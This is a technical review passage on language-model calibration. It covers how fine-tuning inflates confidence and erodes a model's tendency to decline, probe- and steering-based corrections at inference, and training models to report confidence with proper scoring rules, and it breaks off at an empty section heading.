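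### Confidence keeps rising after accuracy levels off

A training example normally has a hard label, which gives the right answer a probability of 1 and every other answer 0. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.6. More training can't improve its accuracy on this example, because the right option already comes first. But the loss would fall from 0.51 to 0.01 if the probability rose to 0.99, so training keeps raising it. The label doesn't indicate how close the decision was.

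In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with LoRA on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Between an early checkpoint and a late one, accuracy rose only from 93.0% to 93.4%, while ECE rose from 0.0282 to 0.0633. For Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy rose more, from 95.3% to 96.7%, and ECE rose less, from 0.0237 to 0.0314. Stopping early would make sense for the Llama model but might not for Qwen.

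Xie, Liu and Yao found that SFT can improve calibration, but they started from a model that was already overconfident after RL. SFT can worsen calibration more in a pretrained model that starts out well calibrated.

To limit the damage, Xie, Tang and colleagues keep a copy of the early model and penalise the new model for departing from its predictions. With p⁰ for the early model's probabilities, p for the current ones and y for the right answer, the loss on one example is

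−log p_y + α Σₖ p⁰ₖ log(p⁰ₖ / pₖ)

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more. The loss is lowest when the right answer has a probability of (1 + α·p⁰_y) / (1 + α). With α at 0.3, the top of the recommended range, training pushes an answer that had a probability of 0.6 early on towards 0.91 instead of 1, and one that had 0.95 towards 0.99. The penalty therefore lowers the target most for examples the model was uncertain about early on. Label smoothing, an older method, lowers the target by the same amount for every example.

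A second penalty uses the early copy's hidden states. It averages them for each answer option, measures how similar each example is to these averages, and pulls the predictions towards probabilities based on those similarities. On ARC-Challenge, the first penalty alone reduced ECE from 0.172 to 0.075, and both together reduced it to 0.036. The early copy was either the pretrained model or a checkpoint after 5 to 15 training steps. With a later copy, ECE was 0.097 because that copy had already become overconfident.

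The comparison covers ten other calibration methods for language models but not temperature scaling. It also leaves out AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The penalties may therefore have improved only the scale of the confidence.

### Training on what the model already knows

In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked which training examples cause the overconfidence. They sorted the questions in OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science dataset, by whether Llama 3 8B could already answer them. Then they fine-tuned the model on six equal-sized mixtures, ranging from all unknown questions to all known ones. Calibration got worse as the share of known questions rose, both on new questions from the same dataset and on other datasets. Three other models showed the same pattern.

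When the model trained only on known questions, its accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while its confidence kept rising. By step 600, its average confidence was above 85% on both right and wrong answers. Its AUROC at that point was 0.77, compared with 0.85 after training on unknown questions, so temperature scaling could not have repaired all of the damage.

Wang, Shi and colleagues attribute this to how quickly the model learns. It fits known answers quickly, after which further training only raises its confidence in them, whereas on unknown questions its accuracy and confidence rise together. The way the known questions are selected may also contribute. They are in the training set because the model gets them right, so confidence near 100% is calibrated on them but too high on a test set where the model is right about 85% of the time.

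Removing questions the model can already answer from the training data does not reliably improve calibration. Deleting 25% of these known questions improved calibration on ARC-Challenge but worsened it on OpenBookQA. CogCalib, the proposed method, keeps all the questions and penalizes high confidence only on the known ones, which it identifies during training by their low loss. With label smoothing as the penalty, expected calibration error (ECE) on OpenBookQA fell from 0.112 to 0.025, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.099. Accuracy stayed about the same.

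CogCalib also did better than temperature scaling on unfamiliar questions. After training on OpenBookQA, the model had an ECE of 0.234 on psychology exam questions. Temperature scaling reduced this to 0.213, and CogCalib reduced it to between 0.095 and 0.148, depending on the penalty. A temperature fitted on one task can also worsen calibration on another. After the model trained on HotpotQA, where it writes out its answers, the temperature fitted there raised its ECE on OpenBookQA from 0.127 to 0.407.

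### Does the ranking get worse too?

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 12 confidence scores on six models and three tasks: translation, answering questions about a text, and school maths. The scores included token probabilities, entropy, and agreement between several outputs. For each of the 216 combinations, the study compared how well the score ranked outputs by quality before and after ordinary SFT. It used the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much average output quality improves as the least confident outputs are discarded. A PRR of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 a random one. Although the study calls the result calibration, PRR measures only discrimination.

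PRR fell in 112 combinations and rose in 104. 43 of the falls and 47 of the rises were statistically significant. The study concludes that nobody can predict whether PRR will rise or fall.

However, some of the 12 scores are high when the model is confident and others are high when it is uncertain, and the study didn't reverse the second kind. If fine-tuning improves the ranking by both average token probability and average entropy, PRR therefore rises for the first and falls for the second. These two scores moved in opposite directions in all 18 pairings of model and task, contributing 18 rises and 18 falls, so the even split is partly an artefact.

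Ordinary SFT usually didn't damage the ranking of outputs by average token probability, a common score. Used alone, this score ranked outputs better after SFT in 13 of the 18 pairings, and four of the five declines were on maths. That comparison is hard to interpret because the starting models often weren't attempting the task at all. But PRR also rose in 15 of the 18 pairings between the first epoch (one pass over the data) and the end of training, mostly by small amounts.

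The results for individual answers are still consistent with training raising confidence for reasons unrelated to quality. On the questions about a text, 51% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers got worse between the end of the first epoch and the end of training while its confidence in them rose, and 12% got better while its confidence fell. On two of the tasks, confidence was also slightly higher for test examples that resembled the training data.

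### New facts and invented answers

An assistant can express uncertainty by declining to answer, and fine-tuning can remove this behaviour. In *Don't Make It Up*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3 8B Instruct one set of invented facts, then asked it about fictitious people from another set. For example, they asked when Jaime Vasquez had recognised his inclination towards writing. The original model replied that it had no information about him. The model answered "16" after full fine-tuning and "1983" after LoRA.

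To measure this, Shen and colleagues compared the wording of each response with a list of typical refusals. Their similarity score is about 0.65 for a clear refusal and usually below 0.5 when the model gives an answer. After full fine-tuning, the score for the fictitious people was 0.397. It was only slightly higher, at 0.421, when they updated a random subset of the weights instead.

The paper's method, SEAT, combines these sparse updates with a KL penalty. SEAT replaces the names in the training questions with made-up ones and penalises the model for answering these altered questions differently from the original model. The model can then learn a fact about one person without learning that every question of that form has an answer. SEAT scored 0.603 on the fictitious people, close to the ceiling, and still learned the new facts almost perfectly. The penalty alone scored 0.324, so both parts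 seem necessary. The main results don't include how often SEAT declines questions about real facts that the model knows, so they don't rule out excessive caution.

Training a model on new facts can also make it less accurate on facts it already knew. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, and tested it on other facts it had known before the training. Accuracy on these other facts rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When the training included only known facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

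The cause seems to be interference between similar names. When the model learned the countries of invented places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", it started putting real cities in the wrong country. Accuracy on the real cities fell by 39 percentage points after training on a million such places. When random identifiers replaced the names, accuracy fell by at most 4 points, although the model learned just as many facts.

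Kaplan and colleagues take this as evidence against a simpler explanation, that SFT teaches a model to answer every question whether or not it knows the answer. The experiment shows that this habit can't explain most of the forgetting. But a model could in principle remember everything it knew and still lose the ability to decline, and the experiment didn't test whether the model still declined questions about unfamiliar subjects. The habit could therefore still explain the invented answers in the SEAT experiments.

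When a model learns something, its judgement of what it knows should change too. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) studies yes-or-no judgements of whether the model knows an answer. Ordinary training on new facts didn't update these judgements to match what the model had learned, and could severely disrupt them. The paper proposes taking responses the model wrote, correcting the wrong answer in each, and training only on the corrected words. This should disturb the rest of the model's behaviour less than training it to imitate responses written by someone else.

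### Which remedies work?

Kaplan and colleagues use self-distillation, which also penalises the KL divergence from an earlier copy of the model. To make this copy, they train the model for one epoch on known facts so that it learns the format. They then use the copy as the reference while the model learns the new facts. The table compares the main remedies, each on its own measure.

| Remedy | Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | With remedy | Cost |
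|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping early | ECE, SciQ | 0.063 | 0.028 | 0.4 points of accuracy |
| Penalties based on an early copy | ECE, ARC-Challenge | 0.172 | 0.036 | 0.4 points of accuracy |
| Sparse updates | refusal score, fictitious people | 0.397 | 0.421 | almost none |
| Sparse updates and KL penalty | refusal score, fictitious people | 0.397 | 0.603 | almost none |
| Self-distillation | accuracy on previously known facts | 78% | 91% | under 1.5 points fewer new facts |
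| Training attention layers only | accuracy on previously known facts | 78% | 93% | almost no new facts |

Stopping early takes the least compute, but like training only the attention layers, it can keep the model from learning new facts, because the model learns those late. It also needs a graded validation set. In *Confident in a Confidence Score*, PRR fell by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next, so a checkpoint chosen only for its task performance may have poor confidence scores.

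Restricting the model's outputs seems to work better than restricting its weights. Kaplan and colleagues also tried LoRA, weight decay and two penalties on changes to the weights, all of which left accuracy on the old facts between 78% and 84%. Sparse updates alone also had a weak effect in the SEAT experiments. A small change in the weights can alter many answers, whereas a KL penalty directly limits changes to the answers.

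Self-distillation also helped in a more realistic setting. When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on 15,000 Alpaca examples, its accuracy on known facts fell from its peak by 7.4 points with ordinary SFT and by 1.7 points with self-distillation. Its responses to instructions were also slightly better with self-distillation. None of these tests measured calibration, so self-distillation's effect on confidence remains unknown.

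### Is the signal still in the hidden states?

*Confident in a Confidence Score* and Wang, Shi and colleagues measured only outputs. The yes-or-no judgements in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* are also outputs. These measurements can show that a model's confidence got worse, but not that its hidden states lost the information.

Xie, Tang and colleagues conclude that the hidden states gradually lose their "uncertainty awareness". Their evidence for language models is a set of two-dimensional plots of the hidden states, in which paler points mark lower output confidence. As training continues, the points form tighter clusters and fewer of them are pale. But the drop in pale points mostly repeats the finding that outputs became more confident. A probe might still separate right answers from wrong ones within the tight clusters.

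Shen and colleagues also rely on plots of the last token's hidden state at the last layer, projected onto the directions in which the original model's hidden states vary most across a set of unverifiable questions. In the original model, real facts and unfamiliar invented ones formed separate groups. After full fine-tuning or LoRA the groups overlapped, and with SEAT they stayed further apart. They report no distance between the groups or probe accuracy, and groups that overlap in a few directions can be separate in others. The last layer also reflects what the model is about to write, so some overlap is expected once the model answers both kinds of question.

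Kaplan and colleagues measured how far training moved a name's hidden state at layer 14, using 1 minus the cosine between the states before and after. This distance reached about 0.05 while the model learned the question format. It then rose to about 0.11 as the model learned facts about places with realistic names, but stayed near 0.05 when the names were random identifiers or when training used self-distillation. The hidden states moved more when the model forgot more. That shift could break a correctness probe fitted before training, but it doesn't show that a probe refitted afterward would fail.

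*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* found that fine-tuning on HotpotQA made models much more likely to invent answers to questions outside their knowledge. Yet new probes trained on the fine-tuned models still separated questions inside and outside that knowledge with a high AUROC, even after full fine-tuning. Adjusting only the neurons that matter most for expressing what the models don't know restored much of their honesty, which suggests that fine-tuning had not erased the information.

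In this case the signal was unused, not lost, although the probes may partly have detected the type of question, as with SelfAware.

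## Why does stated confidence miss the internal signal, and can this be corrected without retraining?

The confidence a model states depends partly on information that is only weakly related to whether its answer is right. Several methods can correct it without changing the model's weights. Some lower confidence on every answer, while others use a probe to pick out the answers that need correcting. The probe methods can improve the ranking of answers, which temperature scaling can't do, but the papers describing them don't show that the corrected confidence is better than the probe's own score.

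### How the model arrives at the number

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found evidence, mainly from Gemma 3 27B, that a model forms most of its confidence right after the answer and retrieves it when the prompt asks for it, rather than working it out then. They replaced the hidden state at the line break after a high-confidence answer with the one from the same place after a low-confidence answer. Stated confidence fell, although the question and answer hadn't changed, and the opposite swap raised it. Blocking the model's attention to the question and answer when it stated its confidence had little effect.

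This stored information includes more than the token probabilities. Measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state after the answer explained 38%. Despite this additional information, stated confidence predicted correctness less well than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens (AUROC 0.71 compared with 0.75).

### Two directions at right angles

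Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, fitted two linear probes to the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The first, fitted on prompts that ask only for an answer, predicted how often the model gets the question right in 50 attempts. The second, fitted on prompts that ask only for a confidence score, predicted that score. On test questions, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the second explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. But their weight vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer.

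Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the accuracy probe reads the first while the confidence probe reads the second. At (0.3, 0.9), the model has a 30% chance of being right but states 90% confidence. Moving the state to (0.7, 0.9) raises the accuracy reading to 0.7 but leaves the stated confidence at 90%. Moving the original state to (0.3, 0.3) corrects the stated confidence without changing the accuracy reading. If the two probes' directions were 60° apart instead of perpendicular, moving the state by 0.4 along one would change the other probe's reading by 0.2.

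Two directions can be at right angles and still give readings that are related across questions. If the hidden states for three questions were (0.2, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.9), with one coordinate for stated confidence and the other for accuracy, the two would match perfectly. Near-right angles are also common by chance. Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero.

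Miao and Ungar therefore also compared ten directions for stated confidence with ten for accuracy. The two sets were about as far apart as random sets, and their best-matching combinations had a correlation of at most 0.40. This suggests, more strongly than the cosine does, that stated confidence and accuracy share little information in this model.

The relationship between the two directions also depends on the prompt. For this test, Miao and Ungar computed each direction as a difference between average hidden states, such as those for high and low stated confidence. When the prompt asked the model only to rate its confidence, the directions had a cosine of up to 0.26. When it asked for both a rating and a solution, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but the name may be misleading because they read the hidden states at the end of the prompt,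 before the model had written any reasoning. The instruction to solve the problem must therefore have been enough to cause the reversal.

### Readiness to stand by an answer

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examines what stated confidence tracks instead. In the experiments, a model answers a question and then rates its confidence. In a separate step, it sees its answer again and decides whether to give it to a user or abstain. The confidence prompt doesn't mention this later choice. The tests covered eight model set-ups, including GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3 Flash. Four of the set-ups reasoned in text first.

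Stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and confidence format. Temperature-scaled token probabilities predicted both about equally well. In the models that answered directly, these probabilities also predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 against 0.51 to 0.68.

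The gap alone doesn't show that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.6, its confidence predicts abstention perfectly, even if it is only a rough estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that a linear fit to the token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness (0.49).

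Kumaran concludes that stated confidence includes a separate component for readiness to commit. But the same result would appear if the model misjudged whether it was correct and used that faulty estimate for both the rating and the decision. Under either explanation, part of the stated confidence predicts what the model will do but not whether it is right.

Probes on Gemma 4 31B gave similar results. At the token after the answer, one probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The cosine between their directions was −0.01. The correctness probe did about as well as a combination of stated confidence and token probabilities, so there was little unused signal at this token. Correcting stated confidence with a probe can help only to the extent that the probe predicts correctness better than the output does.

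### Lowering confidence without a probe

The simplest correction changes only the prompt. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares models' confidence in the same answer when it is presented as their own and when it is presented as part of the user's message. Across six open models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, presenting the answer as the user's lowered the ECE of stated percentages by 0.179 on average. For GPT-5.2, whose hidden states outsiders can't read, the ECE fell by 0.087.

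These gains probably overstate the benefit for a model's actual answers. The models rated all four options for each question, three of which were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in every option would tend to reduce ECE. The gain was smaller on school maths problems without options, averaging 0.080 for the open models.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, lowered a model's stated confidence by editing its computation. They picked questions on which the model was confident in its wrong answer, but much less confident when they replaced that answer with the right one. They traced this difference to a small group of attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between tokens) and feed-forward blocks. They then replaced the outputs of the top ten components with fixed averages while the model stated its confidence.

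Replacing the components' outputs cut the ECE of Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.570 to 0.018 and its Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161. Only shifting the outputs gave a higher ECE of 0.063 but a better Brier score of 0.146. Replacing the outputs may have made confidence nearly constant. A model that was right 20% of the time and always stated 20% would get similar scores, with an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16. On MMLU, replacing the outputs reduced ECE by only 3.1%.

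### Steering the number towards a probe's estimate

Miao and Ungar use their accuracy probe to choose a different correction for each question, instead of applying one fixed edit to all of them. The probe estimates the chance that the answer is right, and a rule fitted on validation questions rescales this estimate. The model then rates its confidence in a separate run, while they add a multiple of the stated-confidence direction to its hidden states. They choose the multiple that produced an average rating equal to the rescaled estimate on validation questions.

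On competition maths problems, steering reduced ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. Each final confidence estimate is the average of 50 steered ratings, so the method takes much more computation than reading the probe. The steering aims to reproduce the probe's estimate, so that estimate is the obvious baseline, but the results table omits it.

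The direction for stated confidence also survived post-training. Applying the base model's direction to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lowered its average stated confidence from 87.8% to 11.4%. Miao and Ungar suggest that the instruct model's overconfidence may therefore come from failing to use an internal signal rather than losing it. But this direction controls the number the model states, so its survival doesn't show that the signal for accuracy survived too.

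### Correcting the probabilities of the options

*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) corrects a model's output probabilities on multiple-choice questions without changing the model's computation. The error in each option's probability p, called the residual, is 1 − p for the right option and −p for a wrong one. Adding the true residuals would give the right option a probability of 1. They are unknown for a new question, so a probe predicts them from the hidden states for each option. CORAL shifts the predictions so that they sum to zero, adds them to the probabilities, and rescales the result to sum to 1 if any probability would have been negative.

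Suppose a model gives options A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the probe's shifted predictions are −0.16, +0.14 and +0.02. The corrected probabilities are 0.34, 0.44 and 0.22, so the model's answer changes from A to B. Temperature scaling can't change which option comes first. With a temperature of 2, for example, the original probabilities become 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26.

The table shows CORAL's results for Mistral 7B. The probes hadn't trained on any questions from the last three benchmarks.

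| Benchmark | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.3% → 64.2% | 0.185 → 0.033 |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.7% → 74.4% | 0.150 → 0.088 |
| RACE | 61.4% → 74.9% | 0.032 → 0.031 |
| ARC-Challenge | 61.9% → 73.5% | 0.086 → 0.037 |
| OpenBookQA | 50.4% → 63.2% | 0.114 → 0.107 |
| Math-MC | 44.9% → 45.7% | 0.202 → 0.032 |

The gains on new benchmarks suggest that the probe learned something general about correctness. However, the largest accuracy gains may partly reflect a weak baseline. The standard templates for RACE, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA normally score the text of each option, as in the log-probability baseline of Armstrong and colleagues. The templates for MMLU and CommonsenseQA score the option letters instead, and on these benchmarks accuracy rose by only 0.3 to 3.1 points across the three models tested. The comparison also leaves out temperature scaling, which might have removed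 much of the calibration error on MMLU.

### Changing only the suspicious answers

*Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents probe-conditioned head intervention, a method that targets wrong answers given with high confidence. In the main test, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solves a maths problem and then writes "yes" or "no" in a field to indicate whether it is confident. It wrote "yes" 97.5% of the time. The method acts only while the model processes the few fixed tokens between the answer and this field, so the answer stays the same.

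At layer 18, a probe estimates the probability s that a confident answer is wrong. If s is below 0.5, nothing changes. Otherwise, the method multiplies the output of each attention head in the next four layers by

1 + (g − 1) · s

g is a number learned for that head, while the model's own weights stay fixed. With g at 0.2 and s at 0.9, the head's output shrinks to 28% of its original size. Training g rewards lowering the score for "yes" on wrong answers and penalises lowering it too much on right ones.

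The table shows results for interventions at the last fixed token and at the five before it. The last two columns give the shares of wrong and right answers whose "yes" became a "no".

| Model and intervention | ECE | AUROC | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, none | 0.219 | 0.665 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B, last token | 0.117 | 0.903 | 82.2% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, five earlier tokens | 0.092 | 0.911 | 63.3% | 5.1% |
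| Gemma 3 4B, none | 0.263 | 0.768 | – | – |
| Gemma 3 4B, last token | 0.169 | 0.817 | 52.5% | 11.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B, five earlier tokens | 0.236 | 0.821 | 9.5% | 0.7% |

Suppose Qwen gives 1,000 confident answers and 780 are right, roughly as its initial ECE implies. Intervening at the five earlier tokens would withdraw confidence from about 139 wrong answers and 40 right ones. Intervening at the last token would withdraw it from about 181 wrong answers and 84 right ones. The better choice depends on whether it is worse to miss an error or to doubt a right answer.

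The rise in AUROC from 0.665 to 0.911 is the best evidence here that a correction at inference can add information to the output. Temperature scaling would leave it at 0.665. The results were weaker for Gemma, whose hidden states separated correct confident answers from wrong ones less well. Li, Zhang and colleagues report the AUROC of the probe's own score only on the training questions, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement the probe alone could provide.

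### Is it worth altering the model's output?

Anyone who can run these probe-based methods can also show users the probe's score. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) takes this approach, training a small separate network to estimate confidence from the hidden states. This doesn't improve the model's stated confidence, so its text may still give a confidence of 95% when the separate score is much lower.

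Probe scores often need rescaling too. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes for whether medical statements were correct ranked the statements well but had an average ECE of 0.341. Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset to the logits, reduced the average to 0.135.

Altering the output makes more sense when the model's later steps depend on its stated confidence, or when that confidence has to appear in its text. For the second case, Xi and colleagues train the model to state the probe's score. CORAL also corrects some of the answers.

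So far, researchers have tested these probe-based corrections only on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and on questions whose answers are easy to grade. CORAL needs a list of options and runs the model once for each. The head intervention needs a fixed format with a yes-or-no field, and its settings have to be chosen again for each model. All of these corrections need graded answers and access to the hidden states, which companies usually don't provide for their proprietary models.

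## What happens when a model is trained to report its own confidence?

Training a model to report its own confidence usually brings that confidence much closer to how often the model is right, and often improves how well it ranks the model's answers. The limited evidence from hidden states suggests that this training makes an existing signal easier to read rather than erasing it. But the trained confidence mostly reflects how settled the model is on an answer, so it can still be high for errors the model makes consistently. The training also fails when the model gets too little practice at reporting low confidence.

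### A reward that favours the true probability

Suppose a model answers a question and states a confidence p between 0 and 1. It earns 2p − p² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance q of being right, the expected reward is

q(2p − p²) + (1 − q)(−p²) = 2pq − p²

The slope of this expression, 2q − 2p, is zero at p = q, so the model's expected reward is highest when it states its true chance of being right. For q = 0.7, the expected reward is 0.49 for stating 0.7 and 0.40 for stating 1. Rewards with this property are called proper scoring rules. A simpler reward, p for a right answer and −p for a wrong one, is not proper. Its expected value is p(2q − 1), which is highest at p = 1 whenever q is above one half.

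The scoring-rule reward equals y − (p − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. RLCR, a training method from 2025, uses this form, which gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the squared error that the Brier score averages. Without the point for a right answer, a model could get a perfect score by answering wrongly on purpose and stating a confidence of 0. With it, the best expected reward is q², so the model gains by answering as well as it can.

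The reward also favours discrimination. A model that is right 36% of the time and always states 0.36 is perfectly calibrated and receives an average reward of 0.13 per answer. If it could state 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one, its average would rise to 0.36. How close it gets to that depends on what information it has about its own errors.

### Better confidence at no cost in accuracy

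In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used this reward to train Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with GRPO on factual questions. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 0.345 to 0.358. Average confidence dropped from 0.869 to 0.403.

The reported starting ECE is probably wrong, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which was 0.52 before training. So the true improvement was probably larger than the paper reports.

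The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A model with the same accuracy that stated 0.358 for every answer would score 0.23, so the trained model's confidence must separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent. On TriviaQA, though, the model became underconfident. It answered 68% of questions correctly, but its confidence averaged only 0.55 on right answers and 0.33 on wrong ones. ECE there fell only slightly, from 0.242 to 0.211.

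Guo and colleagues also compared this training with simpler methods on another set of answers. ECE was 0.036 after RL, 0.185 after temperature scaling of the original model's confidence, and 0.226 after SFT on confidence targets. SFT lowered accuracy from 24.5% to 21.1%, while RL raised it to 27.4%. Most of the answers were wrong, but temperature scaling can't lower a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. A rescaling rule that can also shift the logits would have been a fairer baseline.

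Another version of the model was trained to write an uncertainty marker during its reasoning. A right answer scored 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer scored −2 without the marker and 0 with it. If the answer has probability q of being right, the expected reward is 3.5q with the marker and 7q − 2 without it, so using the marker gives a higher expected reward when q is below 4/7, or about 57%.

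After this training, the marker appeared in about 82% of responses with wrong answers, up from 46%. It also appeared in 36% of responses with right answers, up from 3%. Treated as a yes-or-no confidence score, the marker has an AUROC of about 0.73 after training and 0.71 before, so the training mainly made the model use it more often. (The comparison is rough, because about 40% of the original model's responses had no final answer line.)

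### What preserved geometry can show

To measure how much each kind of training changed the hidden states, Guo and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA). This method takes the hidden states that two models compute for the same tokens and checks whether both models represent the same tokens as similar to each other. Let X and Y be the two tables of hidden states, with one row per token and the average of each column subtracted. In its common linear form,

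CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means that the two sets of hidden states have the same geometry, apart from rotation and overall scale.

At the tokens where the model states its confidence, the similarity between the original and trained models' representations, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), stayed close to 1 in every layer. At the uncertainty marker, CKA fell progressively in the late layers, although the weights had changed by similar amounts in both cases. Guo and colleagues conclude that confidence training sharpens a structure the model already had, while marker training builds a new internal state.

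CKA can stay close to 1 even if training removes the signal for correctness or moves it enough for an old probe to fail. This is because CKA ignores rotation and depends mostly on the directions in which hidden states vary most. Suppose the hidden states vary along only two directions, with a variance of 10 for the topic and 1 for correctness. If training removed the correctness direction, CKA would still be 10/√101, or about 0.995. The lower CKA at the marker doesn't show that anything was lost, since adding new information would lower it too.

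Correctness probes fitted before and after the training would settle whether it overwrites the internal uncertainty signal. The probes that Guo and colleagues fitted to the marker-trained model predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of up to 0.738. But the paper reports no matching probes for the original model or for the model trained to state its confidence.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, a 2026 workshop paper on Llama 3.1 8B, comes closer to this test. It compares the model's stated confidence with its uncertainty when it answers directly, measured from the probabilities of the answer options. The two already agreed better than chance in the pretrained model, and agreed more after instruction tuning and LoRA fine-tuning. The hidden states from which the model reports its confidence also gained linearly readable information about this uncertainty.

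So training seems to have made the output depend on a signal that was previously unused, at least in part. In support of this, changing the hidden states along the relevant directions changed the reported confidence and left accuracy mostly intact. However, the signal here is the model's uncertainty between options, not whether its answer is correct. Some increase at this position is also expected, because a model needs information about its uncertainty there to report it.

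### Confident errors remain hard to detect

The difference between uncertainty and correctness also matters when a model is trained to predict its own accuracy. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. They trained a LoRA adapter and a linear probe together for each model. The adapted model can no longer answer questions, so it is a separate judge of the kind Kadavath and colleagues trained.

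The correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 on topics held out from training. This comparison overstates the effect of fine-tuning, because the 0.04 is for a confidence number the model stated and the 0.73 is for a trained probe. A probe on the original model's hidden states would have been a better baseline.

Yax and colleagues then checked what the trained confidence tracked by comparing it with output consistency, which is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 when it spreads the probability evenly. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the three others. Its accuracy on the question is 0.01, but its output consistency is 0.88, the same as if the favoured option were right.

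For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was often high on questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, it correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the medical ones came from different specialties. Across all the datasets, confidence was closer to accuracy for test questions similar to the training data and closer to consistency for dissimilar ones.

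The models therefore seem to learn early in training to judge how settled they are on an answer, and this ability carries over to new subjects. Later, they also seem to learn which kinds of question they tend to get right, but this does not carry over. Neither helps much with confident errors on unfamiliar topics. This fits the results of Cheang and colleagues, whose detectors had trouble with wrong answers that the model recalled from a real association.

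### Training a yes-or-no judgement

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models to say whether they know an answer. They asked each trivia question and the matching "do you know?" question in separate conversations, so the model couldn't judge an answer it had just seen. Their method, ESMA, uses an evolution strategy instead of gradients. In each round, it creates many variants of the model by adding small random changes to the weights, scores each variant, and updates the weights by the score-weighted average of the changes.

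In one variant, the model gets one point for a right answer and another for correctly saying yes or no when asked whether its answer is right. Saying yes has the higher expected reward whenever q, the probability that the answer is right, is above one half. As with the scoring rule, the point for a right answer removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose and then truthfully say no.

| Qwen2.5 model | Accuracy | d′ of the yes-or-no judgement |
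|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 42.9% → 41.9% | 0.20 → 0.93 |
| 3B | 35.7% → 51.2% | 0.29 → 1.02 |
| 7B | 50.4% → 60.7% | 0.64 → 0.94 |

Ranking questions by the relative probability of "yes" gave an AUROC of about 0.75 at all three model sizes. Park and colleagues don't report ECE, and the reward only requires the probability of "yes" to be on the right side of one half, not to be calibrated. Accuracy also changed a lot for the two larger models, so the trained versions were judging partly different answers.

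The skill also carried over to facts the models had learned recently. Park and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5B model on invented events, which raised its accuracy on questions about them from 1% to 52% but left the d′ of its judgements at 0.20. ESMA training on ordinary trivia then raised d′ to 0.65, even though the model had never practised judging its knowledge of the invented events. Familiarity from pretraining can't explain this result. But all these tests measure outputs, so they don't show what ESMA does to the internal signal.

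### When the examples are all confident

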